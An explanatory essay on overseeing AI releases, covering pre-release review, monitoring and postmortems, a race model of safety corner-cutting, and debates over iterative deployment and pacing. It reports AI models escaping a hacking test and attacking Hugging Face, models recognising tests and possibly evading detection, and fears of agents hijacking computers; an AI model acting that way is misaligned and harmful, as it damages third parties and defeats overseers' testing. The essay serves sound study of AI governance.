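# Fast deployment, continuous monitoring and retrospective review of AI failures

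## Three kinds of oversight: before release, during use and after failure

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI systems and the people who build them. It covers the decision to release a system, monitoring during use, and investigation after it fails. Developers do much of this work themselves, under time pressure. A company preparing a new model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) usually sets a release date, and sales staff, customers and partners plan around it. The checks have no such deadline, since a tester can always run another test, monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, and an inquiry into last month's failure can wait another month without anyone outside noticing. The checks are also easy to postpone because they need engineers and computers that the company needs for its next release.

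*The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016) divides oversight into planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis of disasters. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote it shortly after a driverless car crashed. He wanted independent outsiders to oversee algorithms in general, including those that run financial trading, healthcare and transport. A developer's checks on its own systems fall into the same three groups.

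### What each kind can catch

Under Shneiderman's scheme for planning oversight, anyone introducing a major new system, or a major revision of an old one, would first file a statement of its likely impact. Reviewers would then approve the proposal, refuse it or attach conditions. In the 2017 Science Friday radio interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared this to a zoning board, which reviews the plans for a house before building starts.

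Only review before release comes early enough when the first failure may kill someone. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software that depended on a single sensor. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), its designers believed that the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots got no training in overriding it. Two of the aircraft crashed. A reviewer with the drawings and the draft manual could have spotted the reliance on one sensor and the omission from the manual before the aircraft carried passengers.

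Continuous monitoring means recording and checking what an AI system does while people train, test or use it. It produces alarms and a history that people can search later. Shneiderman had in mind something like the inspectors whom the US Food and Drug Administration places inside the plants it regulates. He thought them costly but effective, and wanted them to rotate, presumably so that they would not grow too close to the firm. In the lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability*, Shneiderman (2017) offered the US Federal Reserve as another model.

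Some systems work at release but go wrong later because the world around them changes, and only monitoring catches that as it happens. Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks, did well at first, but the success did not last and Google withdrew the site. According to Shneiderman, the programmers had not anticipated how much search algorithms, users' behaviour and the wider social context would change. More testing before launch would probably not have helped much, since those changes had not happened yet.

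A retrospective review is an inquiry after a failure into what happened, why, and what should change. Engineers call an organisation's written review of its own failure a postmortem. Reviewers work from logs, design documents and interviews, and produce findings and recommendations. Shneiderman's model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, and he later proposed a permanent national board for algorithms. The NTSB investigates, publishes and recommends, but does not regulate. He told Science Friday that this could be valuable on its own, whereas planning oversight comes closer to regulation.

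Reviews after a failure matter most when the cause is how the parts worked together, and each part had looked acceptable on its own. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB criticised the introduction of automation without enough thought for the driver. Shneiderman adds that the name "Autopilot" suggested more ability than the car had, and that the design let drivers ignore warnings to watch the road. Testing the software alone would have missed most of these problems.

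Algorithmic failures are less visible than plane crashes, which makes them harder to investigate. A program that wrongly turns down loan applications, for example, may go unnoticed. Shneiderman therefore asked for better logging. In 2017 he said on Science Friday that no standard existed for logging an algorithm's use, and that investigators lacked tools for finding patterns in a log of a million or a billion lines.

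Sources differ on how many of these jobs one body can do. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, gives planning review, continuous monitoring and the analysis of failures to a single independent board, but acknowledges that members may have conflicts of interest and that qualified experts are hard to find. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites Cullen and Brennan's research on company boards, which showed that directors cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once. This is a reason to doubt that one committee, meeting occasionally, could approve plans, monitor live systems and investigate failures, although the functions Cullen and Brennan studied differ slightly from Shneiderman's categories.

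### Habits that keep the three connected

Shneiderman's later work shifted its focus from outside overseers to the daily work of the people who build systems. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists fifteen practices, five each for engineering teams, the organisations that employ them and the wider industry. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents the scheme as a basis for governance, with government regulation as a separate level. Three of the practices directly concern learning from failure.

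An audit trail records what a system did in enough detail for someone to reconstruct events afterwards. Shneiderman compares it to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Engineers have to build it in beforehand, because they can't record events that have already happened.

Organisations should also report near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. In an incident, by contrast, an AI system causes harm or takes a seriously unauthorised action (legal definitions differ). One reason to count near misses is that serious failures are rare, so a company that studies only those has little to learn from. Near misses are usually more common and harm nobody. In aviation, pilots and controllers have for decades reported close calls to a system that NASA runs.

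An internal review board is a standing group inside an organisation that examines AI projects or failures. Shneiderman wants these boards to look at future plans as well as past practices. People who have just read about last month's failure can apply its lessons when deciding whether to approve next month's project. If a separate committee writes up failures, someone has to pass each lesson on to the people who approve projects, and a busy organisation may never assign anyone to do that.

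*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reviewers without enough time, evidence, authority or support add little control, even when the procedure formally includes them. The paper recommends minimum review budgets and measurable ways for reviewers to overrule or escalate decisions. It also warns that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

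### The life of a present-day model

The scheme predates today's large AI models, which go through more stages than "before" and "after" suggest. In training, a developer's computers adjust the model over weeks or months, first on huge amounts of text and then on automatically scored practice tasks. In testing, staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before any release. External deployment makes it available to people or organisations outside the developer. Updates follow, and each gives the same users a somewhat different system.

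Many of these models now work as agents, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing a program and running it. Agents can operate at any of the stages, including training.

| Stage | Planning oversight | Continuous monitoring | Retrospective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Decide whether to start, and with what safeguards | Watch how the model solves its practice tasks | Trace a bad habit to the data or the scoring |
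| Testing | Decide which tools and networks the model can reach | Watch for actions outside the test | Explain any escape, and any ability the tests missed |
| Internal deployment | Decide which staff and systems get access | Watch what agents do to the company's code and data | Examine unauthorised actions and near misses |
| External deployment | Decide who gets access and for what uses | Watch for misuse, errors and complaints | Examine harm to users and bystanders |
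| Updates | Decide whether the change needs fresh checks | Compare the new version with the old one | Find which change caused the failure |

Current practice covers some parts of this grid better than others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of a dozen companies. The elements they share include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections, and conditions for halting deployment plans. Both are forms of planning oversight because they set criteria in advance.

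Public evidence about what happens after release is patchier. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* looked at how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models and found uneven progress. It also notes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send this information through private channels. A company may therefore monitor its models well without outsiders being able to tell.

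Reviewing updates is easy to neglect, because an approval tends to stay in force after the system it covered has changed. AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal for public agencies, deals with this by having agencies repeat the assessment while a system is in use. It also asks them to study how officers and dispatchers act on the system's outputs, since their responses can change even when the software does not.

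### Why "before release" no longer means "before risk"

Shneiderman's comparison with building inspection suited software that had no significant effects until a customer installed it, but it fits a present-day model badly. A house under construction endangers few people besides the builders, and nobody moves in until an inspector has signed the certificate of occupancy, so a check at that point protects the future residents.

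Leading companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, notes that internal access varies from a few executives or select teams to the whole company. It worries most about AI systems becoming users of other AI systems, and warns that serious threats could develop long before the public or regulators know that a system exists.

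Testing carries risk too. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. One of the models was a research system for internal use only, so a check tied to its release would have come too late and might never have happened.

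Oversight at the planning stage therefore has to apply to earlier decisions, such as giving a model network access or opening it to all staff. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Monitoring also has to start earlier, because the model is already in use internally.

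*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes external oversight of these early stages as limited and proposes that companies disclose information about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. In one exception, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

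### A chatbot with a weekly update

The three kinds of oversight depend on one another. For example, suppose an online shop updates its support chatbot every Thursday. Before each update, an employee writes down what will change and runs 200 saved questions through the new version. One Thursday's change makes the answers shorter, but it also makes the chatbot leave out the condition that the shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. None of the 200 questions concerns an older purchase, so the update passes.

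If the shop keeps logs that record each conversation and the version that produced it, finding and fixing a fault is fairly simple. On Monday someone notices that disputes over refunds have doubled. The team searches the logs and finds the first wrong promise two hours after the update. They roll back the update, withdrawing the new version and returning to the earlier one, and then ask why the test missed the fault. They add ten questions about old purchases to the test, and on the following Thursday the employee runs all 210 questions.

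Without logs, the shop can't establish what the chatbot told the angry customers. They may have misread a correct answer, or a human employee may have made the promise. The reviewers can't find the cause, so nobody knows what to add to the test, and next Thursday's update will be tested with the same 200 questions.

Monitoring during use depends in turn on decisions made before release. The employee who plans an update decides what the system will record, and whoever reads the logs can use a written statement of the intended changes to judge what is abnormal. If Thursday's note had included "shorter answers, same refund terms", someone checking twenty conversations on Friday might have caught the fault before the weekend.

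Fast deployment makes this loop harder to complete even when every part of it exists. If a proper review takes ten days and the team releases an update every seven, the next version goes out before anyone has explained the last failure. The team then has to separate the effects of two changes, and its test still lacks the ten questions.

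## Why developers release quickly

A company whose reviews take longer than its release cycle could release less often, but it might then lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that does not wait. Anthropic took that risk in 2022. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, it finished training its first Claude chatbot that summer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. He wanted to avoid triggering a race, but one began anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and set off a rush of investment across the industry. The decision to wait likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

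### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this kind of pressure. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down.

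The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

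The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in ability if μ is 1, but gains little if μ is 10, because differences in ability then usually decide the race.

A team with no rivals would choose total safety, since it would win anyway and precautions would only improve the result. Now suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. A team may not know its own capability because it can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If both teams start at total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning.

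If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The 1% risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway subtracts about 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting, and its rival has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because more victories end in disaster. The teams stop cutting at *s* = 0.5, where a further cut would lose as much as it gains. At that point, half of races end in disaster and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at total safety.

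In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*) exceeds μ, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), which is lower than teams would choose alone. Otherwise, it is 1.

The calculation changes when teams can see each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader has capability 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, its score is 0.3, and the follower can win by setting its safety just below 0.3. That gives the follower a payoff of almost 0.3, while staying behind would give it only 0.25 (the leader's 50% chance of success, times the 0.5 that the follower gets from it). To remove the follower's incentive to undercut it, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4. In general, the leader's safety equals its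 lead in capability (here 0.2) divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a safety of 0.4, the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

The following table applies the paper's formulas to four cases and gives the risk of disaster in each.

| Case | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
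| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and so does a higher μ. Adding teams usually increases the risk. But when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

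Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, development is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a specific reason to cut corners on safety.

### Where real companies differ

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases. Armstrong and colleagues also list several simplifications in their model. For example, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time.

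The model probably differs most from reality in assuming a single finish line. Real companies release one version after another and share a market, and the company in second place can still earn billions. This should make the race less intense, much as lower enmity does in the model. Repeated releases may also give a company many occasions to cut safety work a little, none of which looks decisive at the time.

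The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. An agent that deletes its users' files, for example, will not sell well. But this incentive applies only to faults that customers notice and care about, and a customer may never learn that an agent attacked someone else's server. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that enforced a minimum *s* would prevent teams from cutting precautions below that level.

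The model is too optimistic in one respect. Its teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause, but a real company bears only part of the harm it does to others, so it might choose too little safety even without a rival.

### Signs of pressure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release if it could cause severe harm. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards on the more protective side.

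The clause can be reasonable, because withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if it is already freely available elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful company in the industry influence what OpenAI requires of itself, which is the mechanism in the race model.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release AI systems above certain levels of capability until it had developed strong enough protections. In February 2026, it revised the policy to separate what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved some of the most demanding measures into the industry-wide part. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.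 It also promised more public reporting on its plans and risks.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares commitments of this kind to an early version of a product, which a company tries out, finds problems with and improves. On this view, a revision is not in itself a sign of weakness. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. The reason for a revision also matters. A company may have learned that a safeguard was unnecessary, or it may be responding to competition by dropping a promise its rivals never made, which can still be a sensible decision.

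The pressure also affects daily work, according to David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants leading developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knows, none of his OpenAI colleagues had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

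OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

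Both accounts can be true, since a company may stop one launch and still rush the others. Robinson's essay is one person's judgement of a culture, but he was well placed to make it, and some people still at OpenAI agree with much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who agreed with the core of the critique, that AI has not adopted enough of the professional safety engineering used in other fields. Achiam added that practices which worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Other researchers have also left leading companies in protest. These departures show that some employees are worried, but not how many, because people who resign are not a random sample.

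AI development has also sped up. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, the evaluation group METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the change. If a safety review takes as long as it did last year, the models now change about twice as much during the review.

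Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, the largest such offering on record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The warning shows that the trade-off in the race model is real enough for a company to disclose to its shareholders, though it does not show that Anthropic will cut corners, since companies have to disclose such risks.

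### The case for releasing early

Besides competition, the potential benefits of AI give developers a reason to hurry. If an AI system can help find cures, every year of delay harms people who are as real as the victims of an accident but much harder to identify. Amodei makes this point from experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and speed up economic growth. Someone who accepts even part of that forecast should regard delay as a serious harm.

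Release also reveals faults that tests miss. In "iterative deployment", developers release a system, watch how people use it and strengthen the safeguards as problems appear. This helps partly because a released system gets far more use than testers can give it. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten examples daily. Users also do things that no tester thought of, and the world changes in ways that earlier tests could not include, as happened with Google Flu Trends.

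OpenAI has also long argued that frequent small releases give people, governments and institutions time to adjust, whereas a company that worked in secret for five years would confront them with one enormous change. ChatGPT's launch offers some support for this, since TIME credits it with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years.

Karnofsky extends the argument to safety practices. He writes that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature, so companies should adopt imperfect protections now and improve them through use. This is a good reason to try safeguards early, but a weaker one for releasing models early, because an imperfect safeguard usually does less damage than an imperfectly controlled model.

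Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment and now regrets it. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. But he objects, in remarks quoted by thezvi, to releasing products with flaws the developer already knows about, because this gets products out faster without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon answered that the approach had been a great success. Roon argued that if it has now become too dangerous to go much further, the industry found this out through iterative deployment.

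Brundage does not regret getting some real-world experience, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. His distinction provides a test for any launch. A company that releases a system to learn from its use should be able to say what it does not yet know, how use will reveal it, and what it would do about a bad result. If it can't, it is probably releasing for other reasons.

### When waiting teaches more

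In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology while it is still learning how dangerous the technology is. They model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be prone to disastrous misuse. If a disaster happens, industries that have already adopted the technology suffer damage, and some may be unable to go back to the old one.

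In the basic version of the model, people learn as time passes without a disaster. Suppose they start with a 50% belief that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. A dangerous technology then has about a 33% chance of causing no disaster in five years, while a safe one is certain to cause none. After five years without a disaster, the belief that the technology is dangerous should therefore fall from 50% to about 25%. An industry that waited those five years gets this information without having exposed itself to the risk.

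The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, typically speeding up as confidence grows. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, because more is at stake if things go wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast whenever they do not bear the full damage. A single rule for all industries helps, but it generally does not bring adoption to the ideal level, since mistakes may be far harder to undo in one industry than in another.

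Developers who deploy iteratively assume the opposite, that people have to use a system widely to find its faults. Which assumption is right depends on the fault. The online shop in the earlier example could have waited a year without discovering that its chatbot left out the 30-day limit on refunds, because only customers with old purchases would have raised the subject. But a hospital can learn a good deal about an AI system by waiting while others use it for less critical work.

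Releasing a system to learn from its failures works when the harm is small, visible, quick to appear and reversible. The harm from the shop's chatbot met all four conditions. Each wrong promise cost the price of one purchase, customers complained, the disputes had doubled by Monday, and the shop could restore the old version and pay the refunds.

Some AI failures are hard to notice, slow to appear or impossible to undo. A wrongly refused loan, for instance, rarely looks like an error. If a chatbot encourages a lonely user to withdraw from friends, the damage may take months to appear, and by then the company has released several newer versions. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can do damage that restoring an earlier version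 of the agent will not repair.

Staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and runs a check before each one, can keep harm small while the developer is still learning. It helps less with harms that appear slowly, unless the developer waits at each step long enough for them to show.

A harmless failure can also be a poor guide to how much harm the next one will do. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar flaws and greater abilities could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Whether or not his timing is right, experience with one model is less useful for predicting the next when abilities grow quickly. Robinson similarly concludes that the time for trial and error is over.

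### Attempts to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to give outside evaluators such access. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied that Amodei was right, without backing any specific policy.

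On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced steps Anthropic would take alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

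Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the state of the art, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei would like the law to require all leading developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median results from its model and stresses that the uncertainty is wide:

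| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

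Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figure is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When the training run starts in January, it can presumably use better methods than it could have in November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Although the delay has only a small effect on capabilities, six weeks of security work can still make the weights harder to steal.

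Some critics consider the steps far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85. He wants a full stop. Amodei rejects this as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely.

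The race model helps explain why a company would offer so little on its own. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when one team holds back, but their assumptions are enough to calculate it. In the earlier example of two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ and *e* at 1, both settle at a safety of 0.5 and a disaster follows half the time. If one team switches to total safety and the other carries on as before, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%. The risk of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the careless team now wins most races.

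One-sided restraint works much better if the rival sees the change and trusts it to last. The rival then has less need to hurry, and its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls to about 12%, and even the careful team expects more than it did in the original race (0.33 instead of 0.25). If both teams keep to total safety, the risk is zero and each expects 0.5, but either could gain by secretly cutting its safety a little, so joint restraint depends on each team being able to check the other.

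Amodei counts on a "race to the top", in which recruits who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the same practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and that even its best practices are still woefully inadequate.

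A delay of this kind is difficult to verify. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might simply be between training runs and using its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public false claim. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It adds that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by it.

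Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence, but if the race model is right, they should be careful about what they pass on. Developers find restraint easier when they learn that a rival keeps its promises, but may find it harder when they learn that the rival is only a few weeks behind.

Developers could jointly agree to limit how capable models may become, and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. In the race model, this would remove the reward for cutting corners, since a team that reached the limit early would have to wait. The limit would require a measure of ability that every company accepts and none can easily manipulate. It might also need legal backing. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

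An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so the race model, which treats each team's capability as independent, may overstate how much one country would lose by holding back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

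Lifland is less confident that the United States could slow down alone, mainly because he has a much longer slowdown in mind. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

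## Planning and testing when time is short

A developer that cannot count on its rivals to slow down still has to decide how much checking to do before each launch, and it sets this out in a release plan. The plan begins with a forecast of how people will use the system and what harm could follow. The developer then tests the system, lets outsiders test it, adds safeguards and asks named people to decide whether to launch. If they approve, it widens access in stages and keeps a rollback plan ready. If the forecast misses a harm, nobody writes a test or builds a safeguard for it.

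### The steps of a release plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, describes how the company forecasts severe harm. Staff work out how a model could contribute to, for example, an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They consider cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model. A team can reuse much of this work, so the forecast for an update may take far less time than the first one. But a team in a hurry may copy the old forecast and miss a new use. If the online shop's chatbot gains the power to issue refunds itself, a forecast written when it only answered questions will leave out fraud.

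Tests vary widely in how long they take. A computer can put thousands of saved questions to a model in hours, while red-teaming, in which people try to trick a model into breaking its rules, can take skilled testers weeks. Some of the slowest tests involve fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised material. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may have to assemble data on the subject, fine-tune a version of the model and bring in outside experts.

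Cutting testing short tends to make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's framework treats the abilities found in one round of testing as a lower limit, since users may later get more out of the model with better tools and techniques. Testers will usually find less in three days than they would in three months with the same model.

Hurried testers may also rely on single questions, which miss faults that emerge over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's research. A user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation points to a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. AI models can also mark the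 answers, which saves time, but they sometimes pass a dangerous reply because it includes a warning.

Outside testers use different methods from the developer's own teams, and OpenAI regularly publishes summaries of what they find. These testers need a nearly finished model, so they start late. If training overruns and the launch date stays fixed, they have less time to test.

More time would not settle every question, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. METR (2026), reporting on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that ordinary testing before release cannot rule out that possibility, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that a fixed set of tests covers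 only known risks. It now also studies models in real use and has AI agents search for failures, though their findings do not show how common a failure is.

Building safeguards can take longer than the testing that showed they were needed. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set stricter security rules for the systems in which it trains and tests models. A month later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to upgrade those systems. The developer then has to test the safeguards too. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had taken unwanted actions and found that its new controls caught far more of those actions.

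If the developer finishes the safeguards just before launch, outsiders may never test the version that users receive. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's protections against misuse for cyberattacks, and that red-teaming campaigns it had arranged confirmed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not properly verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

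Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The governance framework adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. Writing this down takes little time compared with testing, and staff can use it to see what to watch for after release. When a decision is rushed, people with vague doubts have no time to turn them into tests.

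A staged release takes as long as the developer chooses to wait at each step. A rollback can take a day or less if the old version is ready to run and someone has the authority to restore it. A developer that skips this preparation has to do it while the fault is affecting users.

### From months to days

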